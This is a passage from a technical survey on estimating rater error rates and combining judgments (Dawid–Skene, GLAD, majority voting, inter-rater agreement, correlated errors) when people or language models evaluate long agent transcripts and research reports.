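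The expectation step uses these rates to update the labels. The odds of failure start at 2.67/3.33 = 0.8. On transcript 6, A's flag multiplies them by 0.875/0.20 = 4.375, B's pass by 0.375/0.90 = 0.417 and C's flag by 0.75/0.30 = 2.5. The resulting odds are 3.65, a probability of 78%. Transcript 2 also has two flags, but its probability rises to 89% because B's flag raises the odds more than C's. This is because B never flagged a transcript alone, whereas C flagged transcript 4, which both other raters passed.

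The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. In this example, the estimated probability of failure approaches 1 for transcripts 1, 2 and 6, and 0 for the other three. A's estimated error rates fall to zero, so A's rating alone determines the result for each transcript. The only evidence that A makes no errors is that the other raters never outvoted A on these six transcripts. EM has found the values that best fit the ratings, but six transcripts are too few to make those values reliable.

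### What the estimates depend on

Without other information, the model needs at least three raters to judge the same transcripts before it can estimate their error rates, so two ratings of every transcript are not enough. Two raters can produce four combinations of verdicts on a transcript, and because the frequencies of these combinations add up to one, they provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, which are the failure rate and two error rates for each rater. With a third rater, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

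The algorithm also needs suitable starting guesses. If the guesses for the six transcripts were reversed, so that two flags out of three meant a 33% chance of failure, every later step would be reversed too. EM would produce estimates in which A is always wrong and flagged transcripts are sound. This solution has exactly the same likelihood as the sensible one, so the analyst can't rule it out from the ratings alone and has to assume that raters flag failures more often than they flag sound transcripts. Starting from the vote shares builds in that assumption.

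This condition is weaker than being right about most failures. The raters in the earlier example miss 60% of failures, but they flag failures twenty times as often as sound transcripts. With enough transcripts, the estimates move in the right direction even if they start from majority verdicts, which count 68% of those failures as sound. After one round, the estimated failure probability of a transcript with two flags out of five rises from zero to 29%.

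Published accounts differ on how much EM's starting point matters, perhaps because they consider different ranges of starting points. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, call EM highly sensitive to its starting point. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, ran a related algorithm from 50 random starting points, and its accuracy barely changed. But none of them gave any rater a negative ability, which excluded the reversed solution from the outset.

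Including items with known answers offers firmer protection. Whitehill and colleagues suggest holding the labels of these items fixed in the model, which also improves the estimates of the raters' errors. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) relabelled a test set of 15,446 ten-second video clips and put two clips with expert labels into every batch of 20. They rejected batches in which raters did badly on those two clips, then combined the remaining labels with Dawid–Skene. The same proportion would be expensive for transcripts, because raters would spend a tenth of their reading time on transcripts whose answers are already known.

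Finally, the model assumes that each rater's error rates stay fixed and that raters make errors independently of one another. If a rater reads carefully in the morning and skims in the afternoon, the model estimates one confusion matrix that averages the two and is inaccurate for both. If two raters tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

### How many transcripts each rater must rate

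Karger and colleagues calculated how much money estimated accuracies can save. In their model, a rater has the same accuracy p on both kinds of item, and all items are equally difficult. They summarise the quality of a crowd as

q = average of (2p − 1)²

Guessers contribute 0 to this average and perfect raters contribute 1. (The calculation assumes that raters are right more than half the time on average, because people who were always wrong would also contribute 1.)

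Their method needs a number of ratings per item proportional to (1/q) log(1/ε) to reduce the error rate to ε. For the least favourable mix of raters, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with every rater's accuracy known. Majority voting can need a number proportional to (1/q²) log(1/ε). Suppose one rater in ten always knows the answer and the rest guess at random. Then q is 0.1, so the number of ratings scales with 10 log(1/ε) for their method and 100 log(1/ε) for majority voting. The advantage disappears when all raters are equally accurate, because there are no better raters to find.

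The saving also depends on how many items each rater judges. With ℓ ratings per item and r items per rater, Karger and colleagues found that estimating accuracies beats majority voting only when

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

Below that threshold, neither their method nor EM improved on a majority vote in their simulations. If every transcript gets three ratings, a crowd with a q of 0.16 (an accuracy of 0.7) crosses the threshold once each rater has judged 21 transcripts. With a q of 0.04 (an accuracy of 0.6), each rater has to judge 314. At 25 minutes per transcript, that is about nine hours of work per rater for the more accurate crowd and 131 for the less accurate one, which has the greater need to separate good raters from bad.

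In practice the threshold may be higher. Karger and colleagues asked 28 Mechanical Turk workers to compare colours in 50 small tasks and estimated q at about 0.175, which implies a threshold of about five ratings per task. But their method only began to beat majority voting at around eight.

Karger and colleagues also found that choosing each task based on earlier answers saves little more in the worst case if workers come and go. It can help much more when an organiser can identify good raters and hire them again. This is closer to the situation with long transcripts, whose raters usually belong to a small, known group. For choosing between crowds, Karger and colleagues recommend the one with the highest q per dollar. By that rule, one rater with accuracy 0.9 is worth four with accuracy 0.7. The exact error exponent gives 5.9 instead of four, because q approximates it well only for raters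 near chance.

### Why long outputs starve the model

A rater who judges 20 transcripts at 25 minutes each works for more than eight hours, but sees only about four failures if 20% of transcripts are failures. If the rater's true sensitivity is 0.4, an estimate of it from four failures has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/4) = 0.245, even when the correct labels are known. Chance will make some equally sensitive raters look useless and others excellent, since 13% of them will flag none of their four failures and 18% will flag three or four.

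The false-alarm rate causes a different problem. About 72% of these raters will flag none of 16 sound transcripts, so their estimated false-alarm rate will be zero and their flags will receive infinite weight. This is why rater A appeared infallible in the six-transcript example. The model also has to estimate the correct labels, so its estimates are more uncertain than these figures suggest.

Estimating sensitivity with a standard error of 0.1 takes 24 failures, or 120 transcripts and 50 hours of reading per rater. A standard error of 0.05 takes 96 failures, or 480 transcripts and 200 hours. The number of transcripts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so at a failure rate of 5%, the same precision takes four times as many transcripts.

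The best results for Dawid–Skene come from studies with far more ratings per rater. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated 12 annotators of mixed ability labelling 1,500 items, with three, five or seven labels per item, so each annotator judged 375 to 875 items on average. Dawid–Skene recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. Its lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when the annotators missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms, as in the missed-failure example. The simulated annotators erred independently, as the model requires, so these gains are closer to a best case than to a forecast. The lead also depended on how much the annotators differed in ability, and it shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two who were right less than half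 the time.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule that may appeal to some organisations because it is easy to audit. Each annotator had a score that rose with every vote for the winning side, up to a cap, and fell with every vote against it. Anyone who agreed with the consensus more often than not eventually reached the cap, so experts and mediocre annotators ended with the same median weight. With three votes per item, the rule gave the same accuracy as a plain majority vote.

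### Transcripts of unequal difficulty

In the Dawid–Skene model, a rater is equally likely to miss every failure. In practice, some failures are obvious and others, such as the misread unit in the library example, are hard to see. Whitehill and colleagues added difficulty in a model called GLAD:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability, and 1/β is the item's difficulty. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, and 62% of the time when β is 0.25. EM estimates α and β along with the labels, so a mistake on an easy item lowers a rater's estimated ability more than a mistake on a hard one, where even able raters are close to guessing.

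In one simulation, 50 labelers judged 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All the labelers were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad labelers 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but majority voting would have an 11.2% error rate only if bad labelers greatly outnumbered good ones. The simulation therefore favours a method that can identify a few good labelers among many bad ones.

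Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs. With about 22 labels per photograph, GLAD's results matched the expert labels for 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority voting.

GLAD cannot represent an error in a transcript that misleads most competent raters, because as difficulty rises, the accuracy of any rater with positive ability falls towards 50% but never below it. Item response theory, the statistical study of test questions and the people who answer them, has a formula that can. In its simplest version, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))), where θ is ability and b is difficulty, so a rater with an ability of 1 is right only 12% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 3. But if nobody knows the correct answers, a transcript that misleads nearly everyone produces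 the same ratings as an easy one on which nearly everyone is right, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence even with this formula.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested models of this kind on six sets of crowd labels with known answers. The models gave the best labels on four of the six, though by small margins. On all but one set, their estimates of rater ability closely matched those from models given the correct answers. Their estimates of item difficulty were less reliable. The average rater had labelled 34 items in one set and between 67 and about 2,600 in the others. If each transcript gets three ratings and each rater reads 20 transcripts, the data contain less information about each rater than any of these sets did, and very little about the difficulty of any one transcript.

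### When a simple majority is as good

An analyst who cannot estimate individual error rates may not need them. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with the best possible rule, which uses both the raters' error rates and how common each answer is. In the paper's first case, all raters have the same error rate, below one half, whichever of the two answers is correct. Majority voting then gives the same verdict as the best rule on every item, for a panel of any odd size, provided that the rarer answer's share of items is larger than the error rate.

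When 20% of transcripts are failures, a majority vote meets this condition if each rater is right 90% of the time, but not if each is right only 70% of the time. At 70%, three flags out of five raise the odds of failure from 0.25 to only 0.25 × 0.7/0.3 = 0.58, so the best rule is to require four flags. A majority vote therefore rejects too many sound transcripts here, whereas it passed too many bad ones in the missed-failure example.

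Purificato and colleagues also derived a condition for raters whose sensitivity and specificity differ, but it requires both to exceed one half, so it does not apply to the raters who catch 40% of failures. Whether a majority vote is good enough for a set of transcripts therefore depends largely on whether the typical rater notices more than half of the failures, which overall accuracy does not measure.

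On real data, the results broadly followed the theory. For 500 items split evenly between two answers, with 20 labels each, majority voting and the informed rule gave the same answer on every item and were right on 94.2%. For 2,040 items split 78 to 22, with about five labels each, majority voting was right on 74.0% and the informed rule on 78.4%. But the informed rule treated all workers as identical, so even where majority voting matched it, weighting workers individually could still improve accuracy. On another dataset, with 4,999 items, majority voting was right on 88.7%, the informed rule on 89.1%, and a method that weighted workers individually on 91.7%.

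Some researchers use majority voting because it is simple. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority voting to combine labels from eleven language models, citing earlier studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD in groups of 10 to 20 good annotators. Those findings are compatible with Beskorovainyi's results, because estimated weights help most when some raters are much worse than others.

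### Small evaluation sets

Confusion matrices need even more data when raters use a scale. On a five-point scale, each matrix has 25 cells, too many to estimate from a few dozen items. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) instead uses a model with five parameters per judge, which places every item on a single scale of quality. One parameter describes how closely a judge's scores follow that quality, and the other four mark the points at which the judge moves from one score to the next. The model gives weights close to zero to judges whose scores hardly follow the common scale.

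Ahn tested this with language models as the judges and measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries scored by five judges, AGORA reached 0.556, Dawid–Skene 0.555 and a plain average 0.521. With only 50 summaries, AGORA fell to 0.550, while Dawid–Skene fell to 0.529, close to the plain average at 0.526. At that size, 86% of the cells in the confusion matrices had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% for all 1,600 summaries.

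The advantage over a plain average was often smaller than this. Across 30 randomly chosen panels of five judges, again with 50 summaries, AGORA averaged 0.518, compared with 0.510 for the plain average. On translations the two tied at 0.442, and Dawid–Skene was lower at 0.423. AGORA helped more when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much less than others did. An analyst can check for this before collecting any reference labels. Human panels may behave differently because few people will read every transcript, whereas all of Ahn's judges scored every item.

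AGORA also needs no fewer parameters than the full confusion matrix when ratings are pass-or-fail. Each row of the matrix sums to one, so two labels leave two free parameters per rater, the same number AGORA uses. To save data, an analyst can estimate one sensitivity and one specificity for the whole group. Suppose 25 raters judge 20 transcripts each, giving five ratings for each of 100 transcripts. If 20 of the transcripts are failures, they receive 100 ratings in total. The standard error of the group's sensitivity is then about 0.05 if the correct labels are known, compared with 0.245 for one rater. The group estimate is precise enough to choose between the two-flag and any-flag rules, but it gives the best and worst raters the same weight.

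A compromise is to start each rater's estimate at the group's figure and adjust it using their own record. If the group catches 40% of failures, the analyst can add ten imaginary failures, four of them caught, to each rater's record. A rater who flags three of four real failures then has an estimated sensitivity of 7/14, or 50%, rather than 75%. If the rater had caught 72 of 96 real failures, the imaginary ones would have little effect and the estimate would be 72%.

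## How far human raters agree on transcripts and reports

The calculations so far have assumed a level of rater accuracy, usually between 60% and 90%. Researchers who study long outputs mostly measure agreement instead, by giving the same material to two or more people.

Two groups had more than one person rate the same agent transcripts. For *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students read runs of agents that operate desktop applications and mark each item on a checklist as pass or fail. A run counted as complete only if it passed every item. A second student repeated the work on 30% of the runs from three of the agents. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang and colleagues asked their 22 postgraduates which role in a team of agents was responsible for a failure and which step introduced the decisive error. Two or three people answered independently for 294 of the runs, which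 gives 310 pairs of answers.

In *IHBench*, Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers judge how voice agents recover when a customer interrupts them. Some workers chose the better of two replies, and others answered yes-or-no questions about a single reply. The conversations averaged 30 messages, but the workers read a language model's summary and listened to only the last two rounds.

Two other groups studied research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons between two reports on the same question. Three people from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes per comparison.

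In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews and AI systems wrote the others. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms, 908 in total.

| Study | Question | Agreement between two raters | Kappa |
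|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Did the agent complete the task? | 89.2% to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which role was responsible? | 66.1% | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which step introduced the error? | 40.3% | not given |
| Salimi and colleagues | Which reply is better? | 72% | 0.43 |
| Salimi and colleagues | Does the reply meet this criterion? | 73% | 0.40 |
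| Lv and colleagues | Which report is better? | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Hwang and colleagues | How do three reports rank? | 55.0% | not given |
| Kim and colleagues | Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| Kim and colleagues | How significant is it, on three levels? | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Kim and colleagues | Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

### Outcomes and causes

Raters agreed most often on whether an agent had completed its task and least often on which step had gone wrong. A rater can usually judge completion from the end of the run, because the checklist names what should be there, such as the right quantity in an order. To find the cause, the rater has to work backwards. In 602 of the 619 failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, the error became visible before the run ended. The first visible sign came a median of 17 steps after the cause, and in 60% of those 602 runs it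 came only at the last step.

For two of the three agents, the rates at which two people agreed on task completion are identical to the rates that Hu and colleagues report elsewhere for agreement between people and a language model, on samples of 43 and 37 tasks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so those two figures may not measure agreement between people. Hu and colleagues also asked their students to identify the step that caused each failure, but they don't report an agreement rate for those answers.

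Zhang and colleagues do give one, and the details suggest that raters often explained the failure differently. Only 31 of the 185 pairs who named different steps were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% of all pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Most disagreements were therefore too large to come from raters placing the same mistake a step or two apart. Raters who blamed the same role chose the same step 59.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for those who blamed different roles, whose answers were a median of 42 steps apart. In the library example, a rater who blames the unread documentation names step 6, while one who blames the inadequate tests names step 30.

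Identifying the cause of a failure is difficult partly because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which presents the Who&When collection, defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Raters can't observe the corrected run, so they have to imagine it. They may also need to check facts outside the transcript. If an agent failed to find something online, for example, the rater has to visit the website to see whether the information was there.

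The three Who&When experts divided the runs among themselves, and each marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. The group discussed those cases until everyone was persuaded, and then each expert checked another's labels. The share of uncertain labels doesn't show how often the experts would have disagreed, because nobody labelled the remaining cases a second time without seeing the first answer. *LongRCA Bench* raters worked independently, and almost 60% of pairs named different steps. The *LongRCA Bench* runs were about seven times as long, which may explain some of the difference, but experts who feel sure of a label could still disagree.

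Some disagreements may not be errors. Zhang and colleagues note that some researchers look for the earliest decisive error and others for the point at which failure became inevitable. They also cite MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several plausible steps for the same failure. If two answers are equally defensible, a majority vote measures which explanation is more popular.

Hu and colleagues made the cause easier to check by building tasks with a known correct value at every step. They could then look for the first point where the agent's values were wrong and ask people to verify it. For the library agent, such a record would list a grace period of two days, so the 48 days at step 6 would be easy to spot. Someone has to work out the correct values in advance, which is practical for a benchmark but not for most real uses of an agent.

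### Practice and the number of possible answers

The *LongRCA Bench* raters practised on 100 runs before the main work. In the practice round, pairs of raters agreed on the role 53.7% of the time and on the exact step 24.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% and 40.3% later. The group of raters and the definition of the decisive error stayed the same, but the way they searched long transcripts and recorded evidence changed. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, but the later runs were different and may have been easier.

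Raters agreed more often on the role than on the step partly because there are fewer roles to choose from. Zhang and colleagues calculated that someone who always named the most common role for each type of task would match the reference label 40.3% of the time. (It is a coincidence that this equals the agreement on steps.) Two people who picked roles at random, each in proportion to how common it is, would agree no more often than that. If the raters used the roles about as often as the reference labels did, their kappa was therefore at least

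(0.661 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) = 0.43

Chance agreement on the step is close to zero, so kappa is about 0.40. Much of the gap between 66% and 40% may therefore come from the number of options. Counting answers within five steps of each other as matches raises agreement only to 50.3%, because many of the disagreements were large.

### Judgments of quality

In the study by Lv and colleagues, two raters disagreed on 29% of pairs of reports, even though the raters had more preparation than most. Each had to match at least 80% of the reference answers on 20 practice pairs. The instructions told them to read both reports in full, described four qualities to consider, and ranked those qualities in case they conflicted. Lv and colleagues also flagged any pair that a rater finished in under three minutes.

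The choice of reports made agreement harder. To train a model on fine distinctions, Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors or poor organisation and kept the two best for each question. Raters also had to pick a winner even when they saw no difference. They agreed more when the subject was more factual, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. If each report in a pair was equally likely to win, these kappas correspond to agreement on about 75%, 69% and 67% of pairs.

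Hwang and colleagues found less agreement, at 55.0%, although their experts took much longer. They asked the experts to follow their own preferences rather than a shared list of criteria, and they allowed ties, which gives two people another way to differ. They also list agreement on other benchmarks that compare reports, including 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench, 84% for ResearchQA and a kappa of 0.87 for DeepResearchGym. These figures depend on the reports as well as the raters, since almost anyone can rank a good report above a very bad one. A high rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that its raters would agree on which of two strong reports is better.

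The crowd workers in *IHBench* agreed about as often as Lv's trained raters, but their task was easier. A language model had already picked out the relevant parts of the conversation in a summary, and each question came with a specific criterion. The summary may have prevented disagreements caused by workers noticing different parts of the conversation, but it also meant that they would all miss anything the model left out.

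In two of the studies, comparisons between systems held up despite this disagreement. Salimi and colleagues ranked five voice models by the crowd's ratings and compared the result with an automated judge's ranking. The order was identical on one measure, and two neighbouring models swapped places on the other. Zhang and colleagues scored six automated methods for finding the decisive step on the 294 runs with more than one human answer. They then replaced each reference label with the answer of one randomly chosen rater and repeated this 10,000 times. The best method came first every time, by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The order of the other methods was less stable, and the labels were too inconsistent to settle the cause of any one failure.

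### Agreement when one answer is rare

The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28. This is another case of the kappa paradox, because they judged most criticisms to be correct. If the two scientists called the same share of criticisms incorrect, these numbers imply that the share was about 11%, and that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed a little over a third of the time. By the same calculation, when one said a criticism lacked enough evidence, the other agreed less than a fifth of the time.

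Haste is unlikely to be the main reason. The scientists rated papers in their own subfields and spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, about 4.3 hours each. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that falls less when one label is rare, and report values of 0.82 for correctness and 0.86 for evidence. As with rare failures, such ratings are better for estimating the overall rate than for judging any one criticism.

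### Converting agreement into accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate gives an estimate of accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two raters each have probability p of being right, whichever answer is correct. If they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that raters are right more often than not, gives

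p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the research reports, a is 0.714. The square root of 0.428 is 0.654, so p is about 0.83. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of five 96%. Assuming equal accuracy for both answers is reasonable here because Lv and colleagues randomised which report appeared as "Report 1".

That assumption is unsafe when one answer is rare. The formula would convert the scientists' 85.8% agreement into an accuracy of 92%. But two people who each called a random 8% of criticisms incorrect without reading them would agree about as often.

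Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Imagine instead that some pairs of reports have an obvious winner and the rest are so close that everyone guesses. If all raters share a verdict on 42.8% of pairs and flip a coin on the other 57.2%, they agree on

0.428 + 0.572 × ½ = 0.714

This is exactly the observed rate. If every shared verdict is right, one rater is right 71.4% of the time, and so is a majority of three or of a hundred. Extra raters don't improve accuracy, because when each rater guesses at random, the majority is also right only half the time. The next table compares the two cases.

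| Agreement between two raters | One rater, independent errors | Majority of three, independent errors | Any odd panel, if raters share correct verdicts and guess on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 60% |
| 71.4% | 83% | 92% | 71.4% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 90% |

Real raters probably fall between these cases. For example, if they are right 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half, they agree on about 71% of pairs. Their average accuracy is 77.5%, and a majority of three is right 82% of the time, ten percentage points lower than the formula gives.

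The formula therefore gives an upper limit on average accuracy when some items are harder than others, as long as the raters work separately and come from the same pool. A similar limit applies to questions with many answers. Two raters always agree when both are right, so agreement can't be lower than the average accuracy squared. The *LongRCA Bench* raters therefore named the decisive step correctly at most √0.403, or about 63%, of the time on average. Even if every run had been equally hard and accuracy had been at that limit, at least two of three raters would have named the correct step in only 70% of runs.

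### What more ratings can and cannot settle

Lv and colleagues report that all three raters agreed on 57.8% of pairs. This figure doesn't help distinguish independent errors from guessing on close pairs, because both explanations predict 57.1%. When three people choose between two options, either all three agree or exactly two do, so the share of unanimous verdicts follows from the rate at which any two raters agree.

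A fourth rating would help show whether raters make independent errors or share verdicts on some pairs and guess on the close ones. With independent errors and an accuracy of 0.83, four raters would split two against two on 12% of pairs, or about 37 of 300. If they guess on close pairs, they would split evenly on 21%, or about 64 of 300, a large enough difference to detect. Another test is to compare the verdicts of two separate panels of three, which would match 85% of the time if errors were independent but only 71.4% of the time if raters were guessing on close pairs.

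The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, ran an experiment of this kind in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kim and colleagues, two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If each committee accepted a quarter of its papers, for example, kappa would be 0.33. Each decision already combined several reviewers' opinions, so pooling had not removed the disagreement. Many of the papers they disagreed on may have been close to the threshold, where reviewers had little reason to prefer one decision to the other.

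The distinction also affects how to judge an automated rater. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between people as a practical upper limit for any model that learns from their labels, and conclude that their best model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap to that limit. Their conclusion holds if people guess on the close pairs, since no model can predict the majority of three random guesses. But if people make independent errors, a model that always recognised the better report would match the majority label 92% of the time, so 65.7% would be a poor result.

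None of these tests shows whether the raters' shared verdicts are correct. Lv and colleagues warned their raters not to favour a report because it was longer or had more citations. If the raters favoured such reports anyway, they would have agreed more often, but the majority label would have been wrong whenever the longer report was worse.

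## Errors that raters share

All the raters on a panel can share a preference for longer reports, even if they never speak to one another. Majority voting removes errors that differ from rater to rater, because the other raters outvote them. If most raters make the same error on an output, the vote is wrong too, and a larger panel makes that result more certain.

### Why separate raters make the same mistakes

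Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other, but they don't make votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of common cause that remain: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. For example, if one rater misjudges a transcript, the transcript may be misleading, so the next rater is more likely to misjudge it too.

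Raters of long outputs can make the same mistakes because they see the same material and follow the same guidelines. In the library example, they all read the line "grace = 48" and see the same twelve passing tests. If the guidelines tell them to check the tests and don't mention units, most of them will check the tests and ignore the unit. They may also read the same summary, as the crowd workers in *IHBench* did, and miss whatever it leaves out.

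An analyst can try to restore independence by grouping transcripts according to what makes them easy or hard. Within the group "ambiguous unit, reassuring tests", one rater's mistake gives no further information about the next rater's, because the analyst already knows that these transcripts are misleading. But Condorcet's theorem also requires each rater to be right more than half the time, and in this group most raters are wrong. If the analyst pools all the transcripts, raters may be right more than half the time on average, but their errors are again correlated. An analyst can usually justify assuming either independence or competence, but almost never both for the same grouping, a conflict Dietrich described in 2008.

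Dietrich and Spiekermann later proved a theorem with a weaker requirement. Raters must still err independently within each group of items, but they no longer have to be right more than half the time in every group. Their accuracy only has to exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. For example, transcripts on which 70% of raters would be right have to be at least as common as transcripts on which 30% would be. Larger odd-sized panels are then still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100% if some items mislead most raters.

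### How misleading items limit a panel

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Let a be the share of all potential raters who would judge a particular item correctly. As a randomly chosen panel grows, its share of correct votes settles close to a. The majority therefore becomes almost certain to be right if a is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if a is below it. If a is exactly one half, the majority is right half the time. Across all items, the panel's accuracy approaches

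(share of items with a > ½) + ½ × (share of items with a = ½)

Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on 85% of transcripts and 30% of the time on the other 15%. Their average accuracy is 72.5%. The table compares panels of these raters with panels whose members have the same average accuracy but err independently.

| Raters in the panel | Independent errors | 15% of transcripts misleading |
|---|---|---|
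| 1 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.815 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.825 |
| 9 | 0.929 | 0.848 |
| 15 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.850 |

Accuracy is highest with a panel of 15 raters. It falls slightly in larger panels because a small panel sometimes gets a misleading transcript right by luck, and a large one almost never does. This fall is possible because the example has no transcripts with an accuracy of 0.7 to balance those with 0.3, so it doesn't meet Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition. One careful rater who is right on 90% of the same transcripts is more accurate than any number of these raters.

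Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. When five of these raters all agree, they are wrong 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. An organisation that sends only split votes to an expert would therefore never recheck many of the misleading transcripts.

### The effective number of raters

The correlation between raters' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all raters make identical errors. If k raters have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is

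(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent raters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Leslie Kish introduced this formula for survey samples, in which people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

| Raters hired | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
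| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

However many raters an organisation hires, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the example with 15% misleading transcripts, ρ is 0.16, so five raters are equivalent to about three independent raters. This matches the earlier table fairly well, since three independent raters would be right 81.5% of the time and the five correlated raters are right 82.5%.

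The effective number of raters overstates the accuracy of majority votes in large panels. In the same example, the formula treats an unlimited panel as equivalent to 6.25 independent raters. A majority vote of five independent raters would be right 86.8% of the time, and one of seven would be right 90.4% of the time, but no panel of the correlated raters exceeds 85.4%. The formula describes how much an average varies, but the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on whether most raters are wrong about the same items.

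Measuring ρ requires reference labels for many items. In the study of model judges described next, the estimate stabilized at about 200 to 300 items. If five people each rated 200 transcripts and spent 25 minutes on each one, they would need a total of about 417 hours.

### Nine models worth two votes

The most detailed measurement of shared errors concerns language models acting as raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on four tasks with short texts, using 1,000 items from each. Three of the tasks came from a collection in which 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, the rater decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the rater picks the more plausible of two explanations. In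 the fourth task, RewardBench, which has its own reference labels, the rater picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine models | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
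| Prediction for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Removing one model raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The best single model matched or beat the panel on every task, but an organisation would need reference labels to identify it.

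Ambiguous items explain little of this shortfall. Kohli's prediction for independent errors already allows for items being harder when people disagree about them, and that allowance accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same answer, the nine models were worth 2.67 votes. Particular items seem to mislead the models for reasons that don't affect people in the same way.

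The Dawid–Skene model, which overrates raters who share mistakes, did worse than a majority vote on MNLI and SNLI. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote and the accuracy predicted if errors were independent. Weighting votes by each rater's accuracy, measured against reference labels, gained only 0.2 points on MNLI. A method that also used the measured correlations between raters raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

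Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 5.79 independent votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, and concludes that the lack of independence is specific to models. For a panel of nine people, the same correlations imply between 3.9 and 5.5 votes. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each item without tracking who gave them, so the estimates treat annotators as interchangeable. They capture correlation from items that are hard for everyone, but not from particular people who share a background or a habit.

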